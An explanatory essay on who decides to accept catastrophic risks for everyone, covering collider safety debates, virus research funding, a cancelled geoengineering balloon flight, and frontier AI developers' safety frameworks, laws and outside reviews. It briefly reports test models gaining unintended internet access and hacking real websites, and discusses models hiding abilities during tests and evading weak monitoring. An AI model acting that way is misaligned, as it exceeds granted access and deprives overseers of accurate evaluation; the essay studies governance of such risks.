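De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the upper limit on the risk by the world's population. That objection would be fair if Kent had presented 120 deaths as a forecast. A limit only shows that a larger risk would have left traces we don't see, and Kent agrees that the true risk may well be zero. But the physicists offered the limit as a reassurance, and on its own it can reassure people only if they would be happy to go ahead with a risk of exactly that size.

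Some officials at both laboratories considered a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, perhaps 1 in a billion a year. Kent rejects this too, because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

Kent had some success as an outsider, though as a theoretical physicist at Cambridge he could argue with the panel as an equal. The first version of the panel's report had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, the panel removed such comments, said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and relied more on theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets impossible. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the collider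 based partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A more general objection applies to any very small probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is really the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the chance that matters is

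P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the possible flaw adds a one in a million chance of disaster. The total risk is then about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

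Mistakes of this kind are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physicists also make mistakes when a great deal is at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of at most 8 megatons. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

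The collider argument had a gap. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone asking about the risk would live on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2005, when Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this by using the time at which the Earth formed, and still got an upper limit on the risk of less than 1 in a trillion a year.

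The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and nobody knows how to estimate that. A collider can be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed. For strangelets to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable and come in a negatively charged form, and the collider would have to produce it. If a flaw in the safety case had a 1 in 1,000 chance, and each of these three conditions had an independent 1% chance of being true given a flaw, the chance of disaster would be one in a billion, or about six expected deaths. These inputs are guesses, and someone could reasonably choose others that make the answer a thousand times larger or smaller, which is the trouble with publishing a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰.

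Several independent arguments make a safety case stronger, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole paper for arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth when cosmic rays made them, and that astronomy rules out the dangerous ones even if both points are wrong. Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report should not be the last word, and suggested a second team to look for the danger. This seems a modest request, since the physics would have been just as interesting a year later.

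### Taking the end of the world to court

People who could not argue the astrophysics could still go to court. Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the Brookhaven debate, sued over that collider without success. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the LHC until there had been more safety work. The judge dismissed the case that September, mainly because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the machine, too little for American environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue. CERN has legal immunity as an international organisation, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the LHC.

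Judges had good reason to be wary of granting an injunction because of a frightening story, since anyone with some imagination could then stop any experiment. But the American courts never decided whether the LHC was safe, so the only people who ruled on that question were the ones CERN had asked. Courts can usually wait for a definite injury and order compensation afterwards, but they cannot do that if the injury kills everyone.

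### Who decides which viruses to fund?

Some researchers make dangerous viruses more transmissible to learn how a pandemic might start. An accident could cause a pandemic, which probably would not kill everyone but could kill millions of people in other countries who had never heard of the laboratory.

In 2011, two teams partly funded by the US government made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. A federal advisory board first asked journals to leave out key details, then dropped that request after the papers were revised. The teams had already made the virus before the board made its request, and the board could only advise on publication.

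The risk estimates that followed differed by a factor of millions. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year of such work in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two teams, replied that it would happen less than once in 30 billion years. Both sides relied on records of laboratory accidents, but they disagreed about how far those records applied to a laboratory as well protected as Fouchier's. With estimates this far apart, whoever chose the expert had great influence over how risky the work appeared.

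In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. During the pause the government commissioned a study of risks and benefits and a separate ethical analysis, and held public meetings. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new rule that required a committee in the health department to review each proposal. The committee had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would do, and whether the work was ethically justifiable.

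This was an improvement on how the colliders were handled, because the body that funded the research paused and consulted before deciding. However, the department kept the committee's membership and reviews confidential, partly because it said they contained proprietary information, and the public learned from a journalist in 2019 that it had approved two flu projects. The rule also covered only research that the department funded. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause and a stricter policy, and asked for a plan for privately funded work. An elected government can stop funding dangerous research, but one government's funding decisions are a poor way to protect other countries, which have no vote on them and may host similar laboratories.

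### A balloon over Kiruna

The physical danger from the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was tiny. Harvard researchers wanted to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved, which would help them judge whether spraying such particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. The Harvard Crimson reported that the first flight, planned for June 2021 over Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment and released no particles.

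Harvard had set up an outside advisory committee in 2019, but nobody asked the Saami, the Indigenous people of the region. According to *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), they learned of the flight from an Indigenous network in another country. In February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee. They complained in the letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), that Harvard had chosen the committee itself, with almost nobody from outside the United States and nobody from Sweden. They were more concerned about what the balloon flight might lead to than about the flight itself. Once a large spraying programme had started, stopping it suddenly could cause rapid warming, so later generations might have to keep it going for centuries. The signatories wanted no further development without "full, global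 consensus on its acceptability".

At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard's researchers suspended the project in 2023 and abandoned it in March 2024. *An Update on SCoPEx*, the university's statement by Shaw and Stock, gives no reason, but Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the failure to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

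The Saami Council had no legal veto. It succeeded where Bridgman and Wagner had failed largely because Harvard needed a launch site and the company that owned the site cared about its reputation. The Council had a strong claim to a say about flights over Saami land, but a weaker claim to decide whether anyone should study the technology, because people in hotter countries may have more to lose from warming than from the research. Asking for full global consensus gives every government a veto, which is the paralysis problem on a larger scale. Wong's doubts about whether the world could consent to geoengineering at all weaken the case for requiring consensus as much as the case for the research.

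Early consultation can lead to consent. *Dimming the midnight sun* contrasts Kiruna with a cloud-brightening trial near the Great Barrier Reef, where Australian researchers obtained the consent of the traditional owners and one of the owners' representatives observed the trial. Harvard's advisory committee began work years after the project did, according to Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its life. She writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that critics saw it as a way to justify a decision already made, and that its planned public consultation never took place. She also quotes one of the lead scientists as having learned that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". If openness always leads to cancellation, other researchers may also become less open.

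### Did anyone say yes for the world?

Critics of the colliders could check the safety case without having to trust CERN, because the evidence came from astronomical observations and the papers were public. The other cases offer less evidence of this kind. The bomb-makers could learn something about runaway fusion from the stability of stars, and volcanic eruptions show roughly how particles cool the planet, though not whether governments could manage such particles for centuries. There is no natural record of how a newly altered virus would spread among people. As with the town's explosive site, the case for an independent assessor is stronger when outsiders are less able to check the risk themselves.

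Secrecy at Trinity had a serious excuse, because a public debate about igniting the atmosphere would have told Germany that the Americans were close to a bomb. But Germany had surrendered about ten weeks before the test, and the project could always have told the president and a few cleared physicists outside it without informing an enemy. A company that hides a danger to protect its lead over a competitor has a much weaker excuse, because it is hiding the danger from people it might kill. It may still have good reason to withhold details that would help someone cause the harm, as the flu board first wanted to do, but that seldom justifies hiding the size of the risk.

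CERN comes closest to a precedent for legitimate acceptance of a risk to everyone. Elected governments controlled it, it published its reasoning, and it was probably right. But its member states, nearly all of them European, approved the LHC in 1994, nine years before the first safety report, so they were not agreeing to a risk to humanity. The American pause on virus research shows that a government can stop work to consider the risks before continuing, and SCoPEx shows that outsiders can sometimes force a halt. In none of these cases did a body that represented most of the people at risk consider the danger and agree to it. CERN's defenders can reply that it had no need to ask, because the risk was effectively zero. That reply is good if a project's safety case holds up, but it doesn't help anyone who believes, as Compton apparently did, that a real chance of catastrophe remains.

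## Who accepts catastrophic AI risk today?

Compton and a few colleagues decided how much risk to humanity was acceptable in building the atomic bomb. Almost as few people make the equivalent decisions about AI. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say.

Anthropic and two of its main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are frontier AI developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models. All three have published safety frameworks, which are their own rules for managing catastrophic AI risk. This is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The companies worry that people could use a model to make weapons, and that a model could be misaligned, meaning it acts on aims its developers did not intend.

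### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may train or release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors.

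In each report, Anthropic has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. On its own, this is the rule that let the power station's operator kill people on the coast to save the valley money. Anthropic also earns money from the models whose benefits it is judging. The policy contains stricter standards. For example, once companies rely heavily on models that could sabotage their work, a developer should make a strong argument that such sabotage will not make a later global catastrophe much more likely. But Anthropic treats these standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them if other developers do not.

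The first version of the policy, in 2023, was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. That could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic still promises to delay its own work if it is clearly ahead with a very capable model and has no strong argument that the danger is under control.

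The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Requiring approval there is sensible, because the argument is a tempting excuse. But if the two executives judge the risk to be low without relying heavily on that argument, nobody else has to agree, even though a second approver would be most useful for catching risks wrongly judged to be low. At NASA, by contrast, technical authorities must say whether they agree with every important decision to accept a safety risk.

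The company can also change the rules. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic revised the February policy four times by July, and in May it changed the threshold for models that could help make new biological weapons. Some revision is unavoidable because the technology changes so fast, and not every change loosened the rules. One gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. But the main British limits on individual risk from hazardous plants have stayed the same since 1988, and plant operators cannot amend them.

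Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it does not plan to release. Under its policy, Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. People outside the company may therefore learn of such a model only after staff have begun to use it.

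A rating of "low" could also describe very different probabilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people would mean 8 million expected deaths, while a one in a million chance would mean 8,000. Neither figure is an estimate of the danger, because Anthropic also counts disasters well short of extinction as catastrophic, but someone who had to approve the decision would want to know which was closer.

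### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's leadership decides whether to accept catastrophic risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the leadership may accept or reject. Once a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during the model's development.

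A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decision. When the company restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release even if the framework would allow it. Anthropic's policy gives the Trust less power than that. But the committee's members are still directors of OpenAI, and the people a release might harm do not choose them and cannot remove them.

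The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Google may release the model only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate, and the company has extended this review to some large-scale internal uses. If a model poses a serious danger to the public that Google has not dealt with, the company aims to inform the relevant government authorities, but it has not promised to ask for their permission.

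| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | An internal governance body |
| Test | Benefits justify the risks | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The safety case is adequate |
| Further approval or veto | Board and Trust must approve if comparison with rivals is a major reason | A board committee can reverse the decision | None named for the public or its representatives |
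| Must an outsider agree? | No | No | No |

None of the three companies has a step for asking the public or its representatives how much risk would be acceptable. Anthropic usually seeks comments from outside experts it trusts, which may improve the assessment but doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in the decision. The US military at least needs the agreement of a representative of the people who will use a dangerous weapon.

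### How much do the frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, reduce them, and govern decisions about them. Firm commitments earned higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

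| | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Median of twelve companies | 18% | 17% | 20% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A risk tolerance is a threshold like the British and Dutch limits for hazardous plants, except that the company sets it for itself. A company could earn credit without stating a precise probability, by describing the worst outcome it would tolerate or giving a number of deaths. Most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to tell whether a model had exceeded the limit.

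A company that states no risk tolerance still has one, because at some point it stops adding safeguards and goes ahead. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders have trouble scrutinising an unstated limit or noticing when the company relaxes it. Their example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of computer hacking. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out.

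It was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to describe an executive risk officer in detail, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. These low scores do not show that better rules are impractical, because a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 75% for governance and 54% overall.

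The evaluation has some limits. It scored what companies had written, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for an older policy, which had firmer commitments about pausing than its replacement. But the twelve companies are the more forthcoming part of the industry. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks and had not done so, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

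### Can an outsider check the decision?

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders examine its reasoning. It must arrange an external review if a Risk Report covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic judges whether its models have crossed the threshold. The Trust may also request a review but, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not requested one of the August report.

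Anthropic arranged reviews with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

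The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but gives little support to its reasons. This matters because the model's limited ability is only a temporary protection. If the next model is much more capable, safety will depend on the same safeguards, and nobody has yet shown that they would be enough.

Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But METR based this review solely on the internal report, so the review depended on Anthropic to describe its own models accurately.

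The same Risk Report contains evidence that a developer can be wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not cover about 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to thezvi, models in one of Anthropic's tests also had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company found only in a later review. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing failures that nobody outside the company could have discovered, but a regulator would still want someone else to look for them.

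The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies heavily on the first of its eight main claims, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This means that they probably cannot do much harm without showing it in their reasoning or actions. As thezvi notes, the company concedes that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. A single mistake could therefore undermine much of the case, whereas the Large Hadron Collider's safety case had several independent arguments.

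In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Such access is clearly better than having them read a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers its pilot assessment of AI agents at four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

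METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave the first results of the closer access. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason, since helping less careful rivals could itself increase the danger. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and could do little more. But the public now has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic, although METR does not profit from the models.

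METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. A company that applies its thresholds too leniently may also avoid the duty to invite outside reviewers who would point this out. In May, METR (2026) had similarly accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but found the evidence in the report inadequate.

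All these reviews came after the decision. The October one appeared 67 days after the Risk Report and 97 days after the end of the period it covered. Anthropic's policy is to ask reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and the company hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Even then, METR would have no power to stop anything. Outsiders can evidently check a decision to accept catastrophic risk if the company gives them access, but nobody has to act on their findings.

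### What the law adds

None of the main American or European measures sets a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk. The European Union comes closest to controlling the decision to accept this risk. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety or society. A company can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

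Under the Code, a company must write down criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, define measurable levels of risk, leave a margin of safety, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company makes this judgment itself. It sends its framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, but does not have to wait for approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also make them restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

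Under this arrangement, each company sets its own risk limit and the Commission, a public body, checks it. The Commission can say no, but it would usually do so after a release, and only for Europe. Its powers over models that a company uses only internally are less clear. Because each company writes its own criteria, two companies could set very different limits and both comply, unless the Commission decides that one limit is too lax.

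California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some decisions that the public cannot see. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than OpenAI's. It does not limit how likely such an incident may be.

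California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. As a side effect, a company lowers its legal risk by promising less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures", for example, is much harder to break than a promise to stop training at a stated level of danger.

New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed to remove the ban and bring the act close to California's law. It should take effect in January 2027. Large developers will then have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state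 office will oversee them. Under the ban, courts would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant, as British courts did with "reasonably practicable", but companies would not have set the limit themselves.

The federal government relies on the companies' promises. President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. One commitment, as Anthropic describes it, is to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

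On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Without an agreed limit on risk, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but not whether the public has accepted the remaining risk.

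| | What government does | Who decides that the risk is acceptable | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Checks the company's own limit | The company, though the Commission can step in | In use, with enforcement powers since August |
| California's SB 53 | Requires disclosure, and can fine a company for breaking its own framework | The company | In force |
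| New York's RAISE Act | Requires disclosure, with a supervising office | The company | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Asks for internal teams and outside auditors | The company | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |

British chemical works and American space companies also assess their own risks, but a regulator sets the limits, and they may need its permission before they start. Governments have so far let the developers of frontier models set their own limits and make the first judgement about whether a model meets them.

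### The people exposed and the people responsible

The size of the risk that companies are accepting is very uncertain, but many specialists think it is large. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi survey of 272 experts, held in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts estimated the chance of different degrees of harm in the next five years. They answered anonymously over three rounds, gave their reasons, and could revise their answers after reading one another's. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

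The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5%, to models with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and gave 16.6% to careless competition between developers. With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

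The top figure corresponds to about 4.7% a year. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is 0.02% a year. The comparison is rough, because HSE's limit applies to one site while the experts were estimating the risk from AI worldwide, and what they counted as a catastrophe could be purely financial. But even if the top figure were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be more than twice HSE's limit.

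The experts may well have overestimated the risk. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with the practical safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%. The categories overlap, so the combined chance implied by the estimates is lower, but it still seems implausibly high. People asked for the probability of 24 alarming things often give each a few per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies, and warn that the outcomes they count as catastrophic might not be equally bad. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is far below 21.5%, but extinction is a far worse outcome.

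The survey's findings about who is vulnerable and who is responsible depend less on the exact probabilities. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to these risks. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because those best placed to reduce the danger are not the ones most exposed to it. Waymo's tests in Chandler involved the same mismatch.

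In the survey, an actor counted as responsible for a risk to the extent that it could reduce the risk, ought to reduce it, and would allow the harm by failing to act. Being responsible in this sense does not give a developer the right to accept the remaining risk. Similarly, a fire brigade's responsibility for putting out fires does not entitle it to decide how much risk of fire the town should accept.

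### What the companies still decide

Governments can demand documents, punish some broken promises and, in Europe, order a model off the market. Auditors and evaluators can criticise. As of early December 2026, in the United States and the European Union, the following decisions generally remain with the developer, and no outsider has to agree to them beforehand:

- whether to train a more capable model, and whether to stop once training has begun
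- how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and whether to express it as a number
- whether the evidence shows that a model is within that limit, and whether its benefits justify the rest of the risk
- whether to use the model internally, and whether to release it
- how much of the evidence outside evaluators may see and publish, beyond what the law requires
- whether to go ahead because competitors are doing so
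- whether to change its own framework

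## Do AI developers wrong people who never agreed?

Even some of the people who build these models object to companies making such decisions. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake, and that he believed private companies should not make this decision alone.

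His complaint resembles Elizabeth O'Polka's, except that nobody can move to another town to avoid the danger. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The leading AI developers believe that their work carries a serious chance of catastrophe.
2. Everyone alive would bear that risk.
3. The developers have asked almost none of these people.
4. No body entitled to speak for the public has approved the risk.
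5. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of catastrophe on people who have not consented to it, unless someone entitled to do so has authorised it on their behalf.

The first four premises are factual and the last is a moral claim. Most of the theories of imposed risk support some version of it, though someone who only adds up costs and benefits would not. If all five are true, developers wrong nearly everyone by continuing their work, even if the catastrophe never happens.

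### Jumping the bridge

Häggström gives the fullest version of the charge. He imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had even more reason not to release GPT-5 in 2025. Nobody knew the probability of disaster, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the taxi driver, did not ask the people at risk.

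The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-5 could do far more good than a taxi ride that saves five minutes. Häggström accepts this, but he thinks that going from the taxi ride to GPT-5 increases the possible loss much more than it increases the benefit.

Häggström then asks how small the risk would have to be to be acceptable. A one in a million chance of a model killing everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't base his argument on this number, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, crossing the street has some minute probability of starting a world war, but people should still cross. He doesn't need the calculation because he puts the actual risk from continued AI development in double-digit percentages.

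That estimate is open to dispute, but Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their tests can show this. Testers cannot try every situation a model will encounter, and a model might hide its abilities if it detects a test. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström starts from the thought that Altman should not risk Häggström's life without permission. But giving everyone a veto would block nearly any large project, so Häggström settles for democratic consent. He wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

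This retreat avoids paralysis, but the taxi example supports it less strongly. Even if your two relatives voted to jump the bridge, you would expect the driver to stop and let you out. With AI nobody can get out, so either those who want to go ahead or those who want to stop will have to live with a decision they oppose. Häggström gives another reason for requiring democratic consent, which is that AI will transform work and society even if nothing goes badly wrong. That seems to ask too much, since railways and the internet transformed both without a vote.

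Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a blunter comparison in The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert* (February 2026), accusing governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing, which is within the range one developer has given for the risk from AI. Russell holds governments mostly responsible because he thinks company heads understand the danger but only political leaders can take collective action.

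Émile Torres, a critic of the ideas that motivate many AI developers, argues in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that companies are committing tyranny by building superintelligence without people's permission. Torres recalls that in 2016 Altman said OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board. Altman explained that if he weren't involved, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Ten years later, no such elections have taken place, and Torres concludes that Altman was lying. Altman may only have dropped an impractical plan, but he evidently understood the objection.

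### The developers' own odds

The first premise is about what developers believe, and several of them have said so in public.

| Who | When | What they said | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | A 10% to 25% risk | Häggström |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | 2023 | No number, but "lights out for all of us" in the worst case | Häggström |
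| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than a 10% chance within a decade that AI kills everyone | Stanciuc |

Truthdig also gives a figure of 20% for Elon Musk and quotes Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, as calling the risk "non-negligible", but it doesn't date either remark. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

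These are personal guesses, and people who talk about "the risk" from AI do not always mean the same disaster, but the estimates are high. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, so if Hubinger is right, everyone on Earth faces roughly a hundred times the yearly risk of death that British regulators ordinarily let a hazardous plant impose on its neighbours. He made the estimate in a reply agreeing with Coxon, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

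Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low, which matches Anthropic's Risk Report from August. This is consistent with the larger figure, which is mostly about models that do not exist yet. A company can therefore truthfully call each model low-risk while its staff believe that the whole programme, which nobody outside the company has to approve, has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

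### Two per cent at a time

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2%. Aaronson reasoned that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might avert some of them. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

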